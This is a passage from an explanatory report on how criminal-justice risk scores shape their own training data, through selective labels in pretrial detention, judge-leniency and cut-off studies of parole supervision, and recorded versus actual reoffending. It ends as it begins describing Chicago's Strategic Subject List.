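If the court records "no rearrest" for the 160 people in jail, the high-risk group has a recorded rearrest rate of 6%, below the low-risk group's 10%. A score retrained on these records would wrongly rank the low-risk group as riskier. The entries are true, since someone in jail cannot be arrested on the street, but they record Y(1), the outcome under detention, when the judge needs to know Y(0), the outcome under release.

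If the judges trusted the new score, they might release the 200 and detain four-fifths of the 800, which would put 640 people in jail instead of 160. The next records would show a rate of 30% for the high-risk group and 2% for the low-risk group, so the next retraining would restore the original ranking.

Leaving the detained out of the data gives the correct rate only if the judges in effect chose the 40 people they released at random from the 200. In that case, 12 of the 40 are rearrested, which is 30%. But judges see things that the file does not contain, such as a defendant's manner or a relative who has come to court to vouch for him. Suppose 40 of the 200 have this kind of support and a 10% risk, while the other 160 have a 35% risk. The group average is still 30%. If the judges release the 40 with support, only 4 are rearrested, which is the same rate as in the low-risk group. The retrained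 score would then give both groups 10%, and a court that relied on it would release 160 people whose risk is 35%.

In symbols, dropping the detained is correct if

P(Y(0) = 1 | X, released) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X),

where X stands for the recorded facts. Among people with the same record, in other words, release must tell us nothing more about risk. The data cannot confirm this, because it is a statement about people whose outcomes nobody saw. In the first version of the example, the records alone show only that the high-risk group's rate lies between 6% (if none of the 160 would have been rearrested) and 86% (if all of them would have been).

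### Testing a score with the help of lenient judges

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proposed contraction, a way to test a risk score without guessing the missing outcomes. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them are rearrested. A strict judge releases 70 of every 100, and 12 of them are rearrested. To test the risk score, an analyst takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes the 20 with the highest scores. That leaves 70 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the records contain an outcome for each of them. If 8 of the 70 were rearrested, the score chose better than the strict judge at the same rate of detention.

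The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants, which random assignment ensures, and if release meant much the same thing under both. If the strict judge imposed curfews on the people he released and the lenient one did not, part of the gap would reflect the curfews. Contraction also provides no evidence about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained. It can show that a court could choose better which additional people to detain, but not that it could safely release those whom every judge would detain.

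In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used data from New York City to estimate that ranking defendants by a machine-learned score could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. ("Crime" mainly meant missed court dates, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.) Contraction alone could not produce these figures, because a rule that reorders everyone would release some people whom judges had jailed. For those people, the researchers filled in the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. This assumes that the two groups would behave alike if released, which was false in the example of the 40 defendants with support, so the researchers also recalculated the gains assuming that the jailed defendants were riskier than their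 records suggested.

A change in policy can also reveal hidden outcomes. From 2013 to 2017, Kentucky automatically released many people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. APPR's *Pretrial Detention* (2024), a review of research, reports that the programme raised the release rate from 76.6% to 90.3%. Missed court dates rose from 10.7% to 14%, but there was no statistically significant rise in rearrest before trial. This suggests that the people Kentucky would previously have held were probably not much more dangerous than those it already released, though the evidence covers only minor charges.

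### Leniency comparisons

Random assignment to strict and lenient judges can also show what detention does to people afterwards. Researchers compare everyone who came before a strict judge, detained or not, with everyone who came before a lenient one. Comparing detained and released defendants directly is misleading, because judges detain people they expect to do worse.

Suppose a strict judge detains 50% of defendants and a lenient one detains 40%. If 51.4% of the strict judge's defendants are later convicted and 50% of the lenient judge's are, then

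effect of detention = (51.4% − 50%) / (50% − 40%) = 0.14.

The two judges saw the same mix of people, so the whole gap in convictions must come from the extra tenth who were jailed before trial. Detention raised those people's chance of conviction by 14 percentage points.

This reasoning holds only if the judge affects the later outcome through detention alone. Philadelphia nearly meets that condition. Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman (2016), in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail*, describe a 24-hour central bail court where rotating magistrates hold brief hearings and then play no further part in the case. A magistrate can still affect a defendant who avoids detention by setting bail that he struggles to pay, so Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of money bail instead of detention.

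Comparing strict and lenient judges also requires that a strict judge detain everyone a lenient judge would. Real magistrates are not so consistent, because one may be hard on theft and easy on drugs. Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, studied 331,615 Philadelphia cases heard by eight magistrates. A person charged with shoplifting was 30 percentage points more likely to be detained by the magistrate strictest on shoplifting than by the one most lenient on it. She therefore lets her measure of strictness vary with the offence, the period and the defendant's criminal history, race and gender.

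The results apply to marginal defendants, whom Dobbie and Yang (2021) define as those "for whom judges disagree on the appropriateness of pretrial detention". A leniency comparison cannot measure effects for people whom every judge would hold or every judge would release. This limitation matters less for studying feedback from a risk score, because a score is most likely to change decisions on which judges already differ.

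### Convictions and jobs

Detention led to more convictions in the leniency studies. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, linked court records from Philadelphia and Miami to tax records. They found that detention raised the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. Stevenson's estimate for Philadelphia was 6.2 points, a 13% increase. She also found that detention lengthened incarceration sentences by 42%, as APPR reports.

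Gupta and colleagues found that money bail raised convictions in Philadelphia by 6 percentage points, a 12% increase. Magistrates there set money bail for 62% of defendants. Because only half of those defendants ever posted it, the effect of detention itself would be roughly 12 points if bail leads to conviction only by keeping people in jail. This crude calculation suggests a range of about 6 to 14 points from studies that use overlapping Philadelphia cases, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

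Detention probably leads to convictions through guilty pleas. Prosecutors often offer a detained defendant a plea for time served, which lets him go home the same day if he admits the charge. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the median time from bail hearing to trial was 200 days, so a defendant who pleads not guilty may wait in jail for longer than any sentence he would get. If he takes the plea, the conviction adds points to his next PSA score.

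Dobbie and Yang report that detention also made marginal defendants nearly 10 percentage points less likely to be employed. In Philadelphia and Miami, the effect was still present three to four years after the bail hearing. The PSA does not count employment, but some other pretrial scores do. Travis County, Texas, uses the Ohio tool, which adds points based on a defendant's employment when arrested, the stability of his housing and his previous time in jail. A person who loses his job because he was detained could therefore receive a higher score at his next arrest even if he is no more likely to offend.

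### Why studies disagree about later crime

The evidence on crime is less consistent. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention had no net effect, because it reduced arrests before trial but raised them by a similar amount after the case ended.

Gupta and colleagues found that people assigned money bail were 0.7 percentage points more likely to reoffend per year, a rise of 6–9%. They pooled data from Philadelphia and Pittsburgh to get a precise enough estimate, but in Pittsburgh the assignment of magistrates depends partly on the place and time of arrest. This makes the estimate less secure than their result for convictions in Philadelphia alone.

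*The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) compared detained and released misdemeanour defendants in Harris County, Texas, who had similar charges, bail amounts and criminal histories. To study case outcomes, it also used a natural experiment based on the day of the week of the bail hearing, which affects how easily people can raise the money. According to APPR's summary of the findings on crime, detention lowered rearrest only in the first 30 days, and after 18 months detained defendants had 22.7% more new misdemeanour charges and 30.9% more new felony charges than released ones. Those two percentages depend on statistical controls, so an unrecorded difference between the groups could explain part of them.

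*The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022) is the largest study but the weakest on cause and effect. It covers almost 1.5 million jail bookings in Kentucky between 2009 and 2018. Compared with people held for less than a day, those held for one day were 24% more likely to be rearrested before trial, and those held for three days were 45% more likely. For longer stays of up to 19 days, the increase ranged from 38% to 58%. The paper calls this a "criminogenic effect", but its main analysis adjusts only for the type and number of charges, time at liberty, race and sex. It also reports that the result held after controlling for each person's likelihood of rearrest.

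The flat line after the third day could mean that the harm happens almost at once, since nineteen days in jail should be worse than three if people gradually lose their jobs and homes. It could equally mean that officials quickly release the people who look safest and hold everyone else for varying lengths of time. Regression on recorded facts can't separate the two explanations.

*Is Pretrial Detention an Effective Deterrent?* (Holsinger, Lowenkamp and Pratt, 2023) is a version of the Kentucky analysis that describes the sample more clearly. It includes only people who were released and then spent between 21 and 365 days at liberty before their cases ended. The sample therefore leaves out the arrests that detention prevents while people are in jail. One passage says that people held for a day or more were less likely to be rearrested, but the article's tables show the opposite.

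| Study | Place | Comparison | Convictions or sentences | Later crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbie, Goldin and Yang | Philadelphia and Miami | Leniency | About 14 points more convictions | No net effect |
| Stevenson | Philadelphia | Leniency | 6.2 points more convictions | Not estimated |
| Gupta and colleagues | Philadelphia and Pittsburgh | Leniency (effect of money bail) | 6 points more convictions in Philadelphia | 0.7 points more per year |
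| Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson | Harris County, misdemeanours | Statistical controls, with a natural experiment for case outcomes | More guilty pleas and longer jail sentences | 22.7% more misdemeanour and 30.9% more felony charges after 18 months |
| *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* | Kentucky | Statistical controls (correlational) | Released people half to three-quarters as likely to get jail or prison | 24–58% more rearrests before trial, once released |

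Much of the disagreement probably comes from when each study counts arrests. Suppose detention prevents 10 arrests per 100 people before trial and causes 10 more in the two years afterwards. Studies could then correctly find that detention reduces arrests before trial, increases them after people leave jail, or has no net effect over the whole period.

The kind of case matters for the same reason. Misdemeanour cases tend to end quickly, so detention has little time to prevent arrests, and any later harm makes up most of the total effect. This fits the Houston result. Felony defendants can spend months in jail, which prevents more arrests and offsets more of the later harm. The studies also measure different interventions, namely being assigned bail, being detained and being held for one more day. Effects may differ between countries too. APPR cites a Danish study in which the differences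 in reoffending were small and not statistically significant.

A net effect of zero can mislead anyone who builds a risk score. If the label is any rearrest within two years of the bail hearing, the arrests that detention prevents offset the arrests it causes, so detention appears to have no effect on the label. The PSA's label doesn't mix the two because it covers only arrests during pretrial release. Later arrests appear as new cases, each with its own score and label.

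### Whether judges act on the score

When a judge detains someone, the outcome label for that person is missing, whether or not the judge looked at a risk score. The score contributes to the feedback only to the extent that it changes judges' decisions, and several studies suggest that it changes them rather little.

Judges often disagree with the advice they receive. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Magistrates in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh had a risk tool throughout the period that Gupta and colleagues studied, but they still set widely different bail for similar defendants. This variation made it possible to compare lenient and strict magistrates.

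Kentucky has used pretrial scores for longer than most states. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compared outcomes there before and after several policy changes. As Sloan and colleagues summarise it, the scores changed how judges set bail, and both missed hearings and pretrial crime increased. There was some evidence that the effects faded over time.

Introducing the PSA in Kentucky in 2013 made even less difference. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* found that courts detained 25.6% of defendants both before and after the change. Among those released, rearrests rose from 10.4% to 13.4%, but that report's fuller models gave contradictory results on whether the PSA was related to the increase. According to Albright, Kentucky judges were already receiving predictions of pretrial misconduct between 2011 and 2013, so this is also not a comparison between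 having a score and having none.

Albright used an unusual episode in that period, when the recommendations given to judges changed but the predictions did not. The change in recommendations alone affected bail decisions. A county that redraws its release grid can therefore change who goes to jail, and so which outcomes it records, without altering the model.

Sloan and colleagues studied a more abrupt change in Travis County. On 14 January 2013, the county went from using no research-based score to scoring more than three-quarters of defendants. It didn't announce the date, so people booked just before and just after it should have been similar. This is a threshold comparison with a date as the cut-off instead of a score.

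Release without money bail rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and detention for more than two days fell by about 3 points, or 7–10%. Violent rearrests did not increase. Non-violent rearrests may have risen by about 1 point, but only some of the estimates were even weakly statistically significant. The effect on release lasted about two months. Judges and staff were trained when the tool was introduced, and Sloan and colleagues suggest that enthusiasm for it may have worn off.

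Their measure of rearrest covered all defendants, including those in jail, who mostly counted as not rearrested. The same choice reversed the ranking in the example of the 1,000 defendants, but it is right here because a county that wants to know how a policy affects total crime should count the arrests that detention prevents. It would still be wrong for training a model to predict what a person would do if released.

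These figures give a rough estimate of how much the score affects later data through convictions. The Travis County policy kept about 30 of every 1,000 defendants out of jail. If detention raises the chance of conviction by 6 to 14 percentage points, as the Philadelphia studies suggest, the policy would have led to two to four fewer convictions per 1,000 defendants. The estimate combines different cities and kinds of defendant, and it applies only to the months before the effect faded. It still suggests that the feedback from introducing a score can be much weaker than the effect of detention on the people detained.

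Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial in which it calculated a PSA score for each defendant but showed it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half of cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 of the cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They found that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the score rated as risky, but the researchers treated this evidence as only suggestive.

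A trial of this kind can also measure how the score changes the number of mistakes a judge makes, even though the missing labels hide the total. Suppose the judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants without cash bail when she does not see the score, and 560 of them avoid arrest. In another 1,000 cases she sees the score and again releases 700, of whom 580 avoid arrest. Nobody knows how many people in either group would have avoided arrest if she had released everyone, but random assignment makes that number nearly the same in both. She releases 20 more of these people when she sees the score, so about 20 fewer face cash bail needlessly.

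Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to the Dane County trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* They found that the PSA's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, and that following the recommendations automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

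## Parole and probation: supervision set by a risk score

Parole agencies often give their staff less freedom to ignore a risk score than the judge in Dane County had with the PSA. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024) reports that in Pennsylvania between 2005 and 2019, how often a person released from prison had to meet a parole officer depended almost entirely on one test score. The outcome is also easier to observe than before trial, because people under supervision live in the community, where the police can arrest them. But supervision can change what they do, how much of it the authorities find out, and which acts count as failures.

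### How a score sets the frequency of contact

Probation is a sentence served in the community instead of in prison, and parole is supervised release before a prison sentence ends. In 2019, 1.4% of US adults were on probation and 0.3% were on parole, according to *Community Supervision & Public Safety* (Doleac and LaForest, 2022). Both groups report to an officer and must obey conditions such as curfews, drug tests and limits on whom they may meet.

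Washington State and Pennsylvania have both set the level of supervision with the Level of Service Inventory – Revised (LSI-R). This test gives a person up to 54 points based on their criminal record and circumstances, such as work, housing and drug use. In Pennsylvania, prisoners took it before their parole hearings. From December 2014, their scores led to the following supervision levels.

| Level | LSI-R score | Meetings with parole officer | Officer's checks with family, employer or others |
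|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 19 or below | Every three months | Every three months |
| Medium | 20 to 27 | Every month | Every three months |
| Maximum | 28 or above | Every two weeks | Every month |

There were a few exceptions. For example, people convicted of sex offences or domestic violence went straight to the maximum level whatever their score.

Pennsylvania moved the cut-offs twice. Someone who scored 18 would have met an officer every three months if released in 2008, every month if released in 2010, and every three months again if released in 2015. A model trained on records from all three years would treat everyone who scored 18 alike, although the state had supervised them differently.

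### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Agencies supervise riskier people more closely, so closely supervised people would reoffend more often even if supervision had no effect. Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off score can avoid this problem. If the cut-off is 20, someone who scores 20 is only slightly riskier than someone who scores 19, but meets an officer three times as often. If the reoffending rate changes abruptly between the two scores, supervision is the likely cause. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

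Suppose 23% of people who score 17 reoffend within a year, 24% of those who score 18 and 25% of those who score 19. If the trend continued, 26% of those who score 20 would reoffend. If the actual rate is 23.4%, monthly meetings have reduced reoffending by 2.6 percentage points. Subtracting the rate at 20 from the rate at 19 would give 1.6 points, which is too small because it ignores the slightly higher risk of people who score 20.

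Analysts estimate the jump by fitting an equation such as

Y = a + b · (score − c) + τ · A

to people within a few points of the cut-off. Here Y is the outcome, c is the lowest score that brings closer supervision, and A is 1 for people at or above c and 0 for everyone else. The slope b captures the gradual rise in risk, and τ is the jump. In the example, a is 26%, b is 1 point and τ is −2.6 points. LSI-R scores are whole numbers, so the method relies on the trend continuing across the gap between 19 and 20, where there are no data.

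The comparison also fails if staff push people over the cut-off. In *The innovative bureaucrat*, Georgiou (2018) found that officials in Washington had done this by applying the LSI-R in an unusual way, which moved many people to a higher supervision level. If staff do this to people who seem dangerous for reasons not on file, those just above the cut-off will be riskier than those just below it, and supervision will look less effective than it is. Researchers commonly check for this by looking for an unusual number of people just above the cut-off. LaForest-Tucker found no statistically significant sign of this at either cut-off in Pennsylvania.

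Washington's altered scores predicted serious reoffending better than scores from which Georgiou had removed the manipulation. He concluded that the officials had good reason to alter them. Closer supervision might also have exposed more of the crimes committed by people whose scores the officials had raised, which would make the altered scores look more accurate. His finding that supervision had no effect on recidivism makes this less likely. In the US federal system, by contrast, officers can override the risk level that a score assigns, and Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* that these overrides did not improve prediction.

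Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off shows the effect of supervision only if nothing else that affects the outcome changes there. Pennsylvania's parole interviewers saw the LSI-R score when they decided whom to release. If they were stricter with people just above a cut-off, the riskiest of those people would have stayed in prison and dropped out of the data. LaForest-Tucker therefore repeated his analysis on people whom both the prison superintendent and a separate decision tool had recommended for release, because a one-point difference in LSI-R score would rarely have kept them in prison.

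Some people receive a different supervision level from the one their score assigns. As in a leniency comparison, dividing the jump by the share of people whose supervision changed gives the effect on those people. LaForest-Tucker reports the undivided figure, which slightly understates the effect of supervision itself but correctly measures the effect of the score.

Like a leniency comparison, a threshold comparison covers only marginal cases, so a jump in outcomes at a cut-off of 20 provides no evidence about someone who scores 5 or 45. This matters when an agency retrains its score, because supervision may have changed the label of anyone above the cut-off, and the comparison cannot measure that change for people far above it.

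### Results at the cut-offs in Washington and Pennsylvania

Washington State began setting supervision levels by risk in 1999. Georgiou (2014), in *Does increased post-release supervision of criminal offenders reduce recidivism?*, used a large statewide sample to compare people with similar risk who received different levels of supervision. He found that those who received more supervision were no less likely to reoffend. Doleac and LaForest report that this held at both risk cut-offs he studied.

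LaForest-Tucker found effects in Pennsylvania, but they went in opposite directions. His main samples had about 33,000 releases for the lower cut-off and 49,000 for the upper one. He counted a person as a recidivist if, within a year, the police arrested them or the state returned them to prison for breaking parole rules.

| Change in supervision | Recidivism | New arrests | Returns to prison for breaking parole rules |
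|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to medium | Down 2.6 points (10%) | Down 0.6 points (not significant) | Down 1.8 points (weakly significant) |
| Medium to maximum | Up 2.0 points (5%, weakly significant) | Up 2.1 points (9%) | Up 1.4 points (not significant) |

The result at the lower cut-off is less robust than the result at the upper one. Among people whom both the superintendent and the decision tool had recommended for release, recidivism fell by only 1.7 points at the lower cut-off, and the fall was no longer statistically significant. The same check slightly strengthened the result at the upper cut-off, where arrests rose by 2.5 points.

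LaForest-Tucker suggests that meeting every three months is too infrequent to deter people, while meeting every two weeks is more than they can easily manage. Doleac and LaForest note that people may have to take time off work to see their officer. However, an officer who sees someone twice as often may also learn about more of that person's offences, so the extra arrests need not mean more crime. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the effects it reports are modest enough that a study in another state might well find none, as Georgiou's did in Washington.

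The effect of closer supervision can also depend on who chooses it. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined cases near score thresholds in which parole officers departed from the recommended level, and found that recidivism fell when officers chose closer supervision than recommended. If officers can tell who would benefit, their choices may do more good than a rule that assigns closer supervision to everyone whose score crosses the threshold.

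### Randomised trials in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department introduced a statistical model to predict who would commit a serious offence. It then ran trials that randomly assigned people in the same risk group, including those far from a cut-off, to different levels of supervision.

One trial covered men whom the model had newly classed as high-risk, meaning it predicted they would commit a serious offence within two years. The department gave intensive supervision to 447 of them and ordinary probation to 385. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's catalogue of programme evaluations, intensive supervision involved weekly office meetings, monthly drug tests and home visits, and a policy of "zero tolerance" for broken rules. Neither the men nor their officers knew they were in an experiment.

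Intensive supervision made almost no difference to the share of people charged with new offences. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015) reports that prosecutors charged 40.5% of the intensive group and 41.6% of the ordinary group with a new offence within a year. The two groups differed greatly on the other outcomes, which CrimeSolutions reports.

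| Outcome within a year | Intensive supervision | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped reporting to their officer | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| Court hearing for breaking probation rules | 29% | 12.4% |
| Time in the local jail | 67.6% | 55.3% |

Another trial tested less supervision. In *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,559 low-risk people to the standard schedule of office visits or a reduced one. Those on the reduced schedule reported only about twice a year, to officers with caseloads of almost 400. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment* reports no significant effects on recidivism, time to rearrest or reincarceration. In *The Effects of Sanction Intensity on Criminal Conduct*, Gill (2010) also found that reduced supervision did not increase recidivism. She described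 the low-risk group as having a uniform tendency to reoffend despite their varied characteristics.

For this low-risk group, the feedback from score to label was too weak to detect, so an agency could retrain its model on the group's records without much concern that supervision had distorted them. This may not be true of every low-risk group. Doleac and LaForest cite a Los Angeles trial in which intensive probation led to notably worse outcomes for low-risk children under 15.

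Two trials in one city are too few to generalize from, but other experiments mostly agree with them. Doleac and LaForest cite a trial at several US sites in which intensive probation and parole had no effect on new arrests but increased incarceration for breaking supervision rules. Gill also combined the earlier studies of intensive probation and found no evidence that people on it did better than those under traditional supervision.

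### Minnesota's change of rules

Evidence from Minnesota is more favourable to intensive supervision. In July 2018, the state's prison department began choosing people for it by risk score alone, rather than mainly by offence, and reserved it for those in the top 15% for risk of violent reoffending. Duwe and McNeeley (2021), in *The Effects of Intensive Postrelease Correctional Supervision on Recidivism*, studied 1,818 people released that year who qualified under the old or new criteria. They found that intensive supervision significantly reduced general, felony and violent reoffending over 12 months, but increased the risk of being sent back to prison for breaking supervision rules.

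The new rules changed who qualified, so the people under intensive supervision before and after July 2018 had different records. The study relies on statistical controls to account for this, rather than on a trial or a threshold comparison. The extra time in prison could also explain part of the fall in reoffending. Both researchers worked for the department whose policy they evaluated. Still, they studied people likely to commit violent crimes, and supervision may have more effect on this group than on people near the cut-offs in Washington and Pennsylvania.

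### Supervision compared with none in England and Wales

The American studies mostly compare more supervision with less, but *From Custody to Community* (Gehrsitz, Grant and McIntyre, 2026) compares some supervision with none. Before 2015, adults in England and Wales who had served sentences of under 12 months left prison without supervision. A new law introduced 12 months of supervision for those who committed their offence on or after 1 February 2015.

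Gehrsitz and colleagues compared people who had offended within 113 days on either side of that date. They counted an offence only if it led to a conviction, and dated it by when the person committed it. In the first four weeks after release, supervised people committed 15% fewer offences. The share who committed any offence was 2.4 percentage points, or about 10%, lower. After three years, long after supervision had ended, supervised people had committed about 5.5% fewer offences.

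A date cut-off measures the average effect of supervision on everyone released from a short sentence, whereas an LSI-R cut-off measures it only for people near that level of risk. People who offended in January and February 2015 had every level of risk, and the two groups were almost identical in age, past offences and sentence length. The comparison also doesn't have to separate the effect of supervision from a gradual rise in risk, because the date of an offence, unlike a risk score, should not itself predict reoffending.

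However, we can't infer from the average effect of supervision what happens when a risk score moves someone from one level to another. If the first few meetings provide most of the benefit, introducing supervision could help in England and Wales even though adding more did not help in Philadelphia. There are some signs that more supervision brought further benefit in England and Wales. People with sentences of 6–12 months, who spent the longest under the stricter early part of supervision, reduced their offending by up to 8–9% in the long run, while those with the shortest sentences had no detectable change. But people given longer sentences differ from those given shorter ones, as do their offences, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

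Part of the early reduction came from sending people back to prison. Officers could recall a person to prison, usually for 14 days, for breaking the rules of release. The share in prison because of a recall peaked at about 3.5%, two weeks after release. The people recalled would have to offend more than four times as often as average for their absence alone to explain a 15% drop in offences. Frequent offenders were more likely to be recalled, so recalls may explain a fair part of the drop, but they can't easily explain an effect that lasts three years. First-time prisoners had the lowest recall rate but the largest long-term reduction, at 7–8%, which suggests that supervision changed their behaviour.

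American studies comparing supervision with no supervision have been less encouraging. Gehrsitz and colleagues cite research from Kansas, where felony reconvictions fell after the state ended post-release supervision for some people, and ongoing work from North Carolina that finds no overall reduction in reoffending among people convicted of felonies. These people had generally committed more serious crimes, and those in North Carolina who broke the rules went back to prison for far longer than 14 days.

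### Less crime and more recorded crime

Arrests and convictions reflect both what people do and what the authorities find out. Suppose 40% of people on parole commit an offence within a year, and each offender has a 50% chance of detection. The recorded reoffending rate is

40% × 50% = 20%.

Closer supervision then reduces the share who offend to 36%, but officers who visit more often raise the chance of detection to 60%. The recorded rate is now

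36% × 60% = 21.6%.

Supervision has prevented a tenth of the offending, but the records show an 8% increase, so the prediction is self-fulfilling in the recorded data. If the agency retrains its score on these records, closely supervised people will appear riskier than they would have been with less supervision, although supervision has made them less likely to offend.

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the two groups alike at the start, but an officer still watches one of them more closely afterwards. A perfect trial in this example would find that supervision raised recorded reoffending by 1.6 percentage points. That figure correctly measures how supervision changes the label, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know whether supervision prevents crime.

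The arrest records are therefore consistent with several explanations for the 9% rise in arrests at Pennsylvania's upper cut-off. Either offending or detection could have risen by 9% while the other stayed the same, or offending could have fallen by 5% while detection rose by 15%, since 0.95 × 1.15 is about 1.09.

Hyatt and Barnes looked for signs of increased detection in Philadelphia. They reasoned that closer surveillance would lead to earlier arrests, but the time to first arrest was almost the same in both groups. They also found no difference for any type of crime, including drug offences, which officers might discover through tests and visits. The simplest reading is that neither offending nor detection changed much, but a fall in one could have hidden a rise in the other. If intensive supervision had raised the chance of detection by 10%, offending would have had to fall by about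 11% to produce the rates of 40.5% and 41.6%.

The main result from England and Wales, a fall in convictions, probably understates the fall in offending, because supervision is more likely to expose offences than to conceal them.

### Technical violations and returns to prison

A technical violation is a breach of supervision rules that need not be a crime, such as missing a meeting, staying out after curfew or failing a drug test. An officer may respond with a warning or stricter conditions, or the authorities may send the person to jail or back to prison. Only people under supervision can commit technical violations, and each added condition gives them another way to commit one.

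LaForest-Tucker measured this by comparing similar people in Pennsylvania whose parole interviewers tended to impose more or fewer conditions. Each extra condition raised the chance of a return to prison for a violation by 1.6 percentage points, a relative increase of about 10%, but had no detectable effect on arrests. The average person on parole had between six and seven of these discretionary conditions.

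LaForest-Tucker found that the officer a person happened to be assigned affected the number of minor violations recorded but had no clear effect on arrests. He could not tell whether some officers got people to follow the rules more closely or recorded fewer of their violations.

These breaches can make up a large part of the label. Among people released on parole in Pennsylvania, the police arrested 22% within a year, and the state returned 17% to prison for violations. In total, 36% had one or both outcomes, so about 14 of every 36 people labelled as recidivists had no new arrest. PATTERN's label includes any return to federal custody, so it can also mix new arrests with violations.

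The Philadelphia trial shows that a score trained on returns to custody would partly reflect how intensively people were supervised. The intensive and ordinary supervision groups were alike at the start and had almost the same rate of new charges, but 67.6% of the intensive group spent time in jail, compared with 55.3% of the ordinary group. New charges led to some of that jail time but can explain little of the 12-point gap. Most of the gap probably came from technical violations and from warrants for people who had stopped reporting.

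Outside a trial, a department gives intensive supervision to everyone with a high score, so nobody observes the 55.3% jail rate without it. A model trained on the jail records would attribute all of the 67.6% to the traits that put people in the high-risk group, such as age, record and neighbourhood, and would predict more jail for anyone who shared them. If the department used that prediction to set supervision, it would have a reason to keep supervising these people intensively, even though the supervision had caused part of the jail time and prevented almost no crime.

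Whether supervision appears to help or harm can depend on the choice of label. In England and Wales, officers recalled about 12–14% of supervised people, and around two-thirds of those recalls were for breaking the rules. A model trained on reconvictions would associate supervision with slightly better outcomes, but one trained on any return to prison could associate it with worse ones, because people released before the reform could not be recalled.

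Agencies might defend the broader label by arguing that people who break the rules are about to commit crimes. Doleac and LaForest say it is unclear whether technical violations predict future crime. *Confinement for Technical Violations of Community Supervision* (Drake and Aos, 2012) found that locking people up for violations in Washington did not reduce later recidivism. But a 2021 study by Evan Rose, cited by Gehrsitz and colleagues, found that rearrests rose after North Carolina reduced the use of prison for probation violations. The reform also closed the gap between Black and white people in imprisonment for violations. A score trained on imprisonment for violations before the reform would therefore have reflected a racial difference that depended on how the state punished violations.

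The score may also influence the punishment directly. If whoever responds to a missed meeting can see the parolee's risk score, the same breach may lead to prison for a high-risk parolee and a warning for a low-risk one. *Algorithmic Risk and Discretion*, a conference paper from August 2026, sets out to test how risk scores relate to harsher or more lenient sanctions, using a preliminary sample of 25,611 sets of violations from a US state parole agency.

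### How strong the feedback is at each level

The strength of the feedback depends on the level of supervision and on the label, as the following comparisons suggest.

| Change in supervision | Effect on a label based on new offences | Effect on a label based on returns to custody |
|---|---|---|
| None to some (England and Wales) | Lowers it: 10% fewer people reoffend in the first four weeks | Probably raises it, because recalls become possible |
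| Reduced to standard, low-risk people (Philadelphia) | None detected | None detected |
| Every three months to every month (Pennsylvania) | Little or none | May lower it by about 2 points |
| Every month to every two weeks (Pennsylvania) | Raises it by about 2 points | Unclear |
| Ordinary to intensive, high-risk people (Philadelphia) | None detected | Raises it by about 12 points |
| Ordinary to intensive, high-risk people (Minnesota) | Lowers it | Raises it |

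Most of these effects on new offences are small compared with the differences in risk that a score is meant to find. The rates for PATTERN's highest and lowest categories, for example, differed by 68 percentage points. Supervision that changes the rate by 2 points will not reverse that ranking, although it can matter for people close to a cut-off.

Pennsylvania's results suggest how this could work if an agency regularly refitted its score on its own records. Near the lower cut-off, monthly meetings reduced recidivism from about 26% to 23.4%. The refitted score would fall slightly, so some people would drop below the cut-off and lose the meetings that had helped them. This can start the switching back and forth described earlier for a single group on probation. Near the upper cut-off, meetings every two weeks raised recidivism from about 40% to 42%. The refitted score would rise, so anyone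 the agency had mistakenly put above the cut-off would be more likely to stay there.

Returns to custody are a greater concern for high-risk people. A 12-point effect could move someone from one risk category to another. The extra jail time in Philadelphia came with no measurable reduction in crime. An agency can avoid much of this feedback by training its score on new charges or convictions and recording technical violations separately. This would not remove any effect that closer supervision has on whether new offenses are detected.

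## Police lists and criminal records: scores that feed later scores

Even a score trained only on new charges depends on whom the police arrest. If officers use a score to decide whom to watch or suspect, the score can affect whom they arrest, and those arrests can raise the next score. Chicago's police used scores of this kind from 2012 to 2019.

### The Strategic Subject List

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the Strategic Subject List for the Chicago Police Department to identify people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version, which the department piloted in 2013, estimated only a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It counted two kinds of link in five years of arrest records. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if police had arrested them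 together with someone who had a first-degree link.

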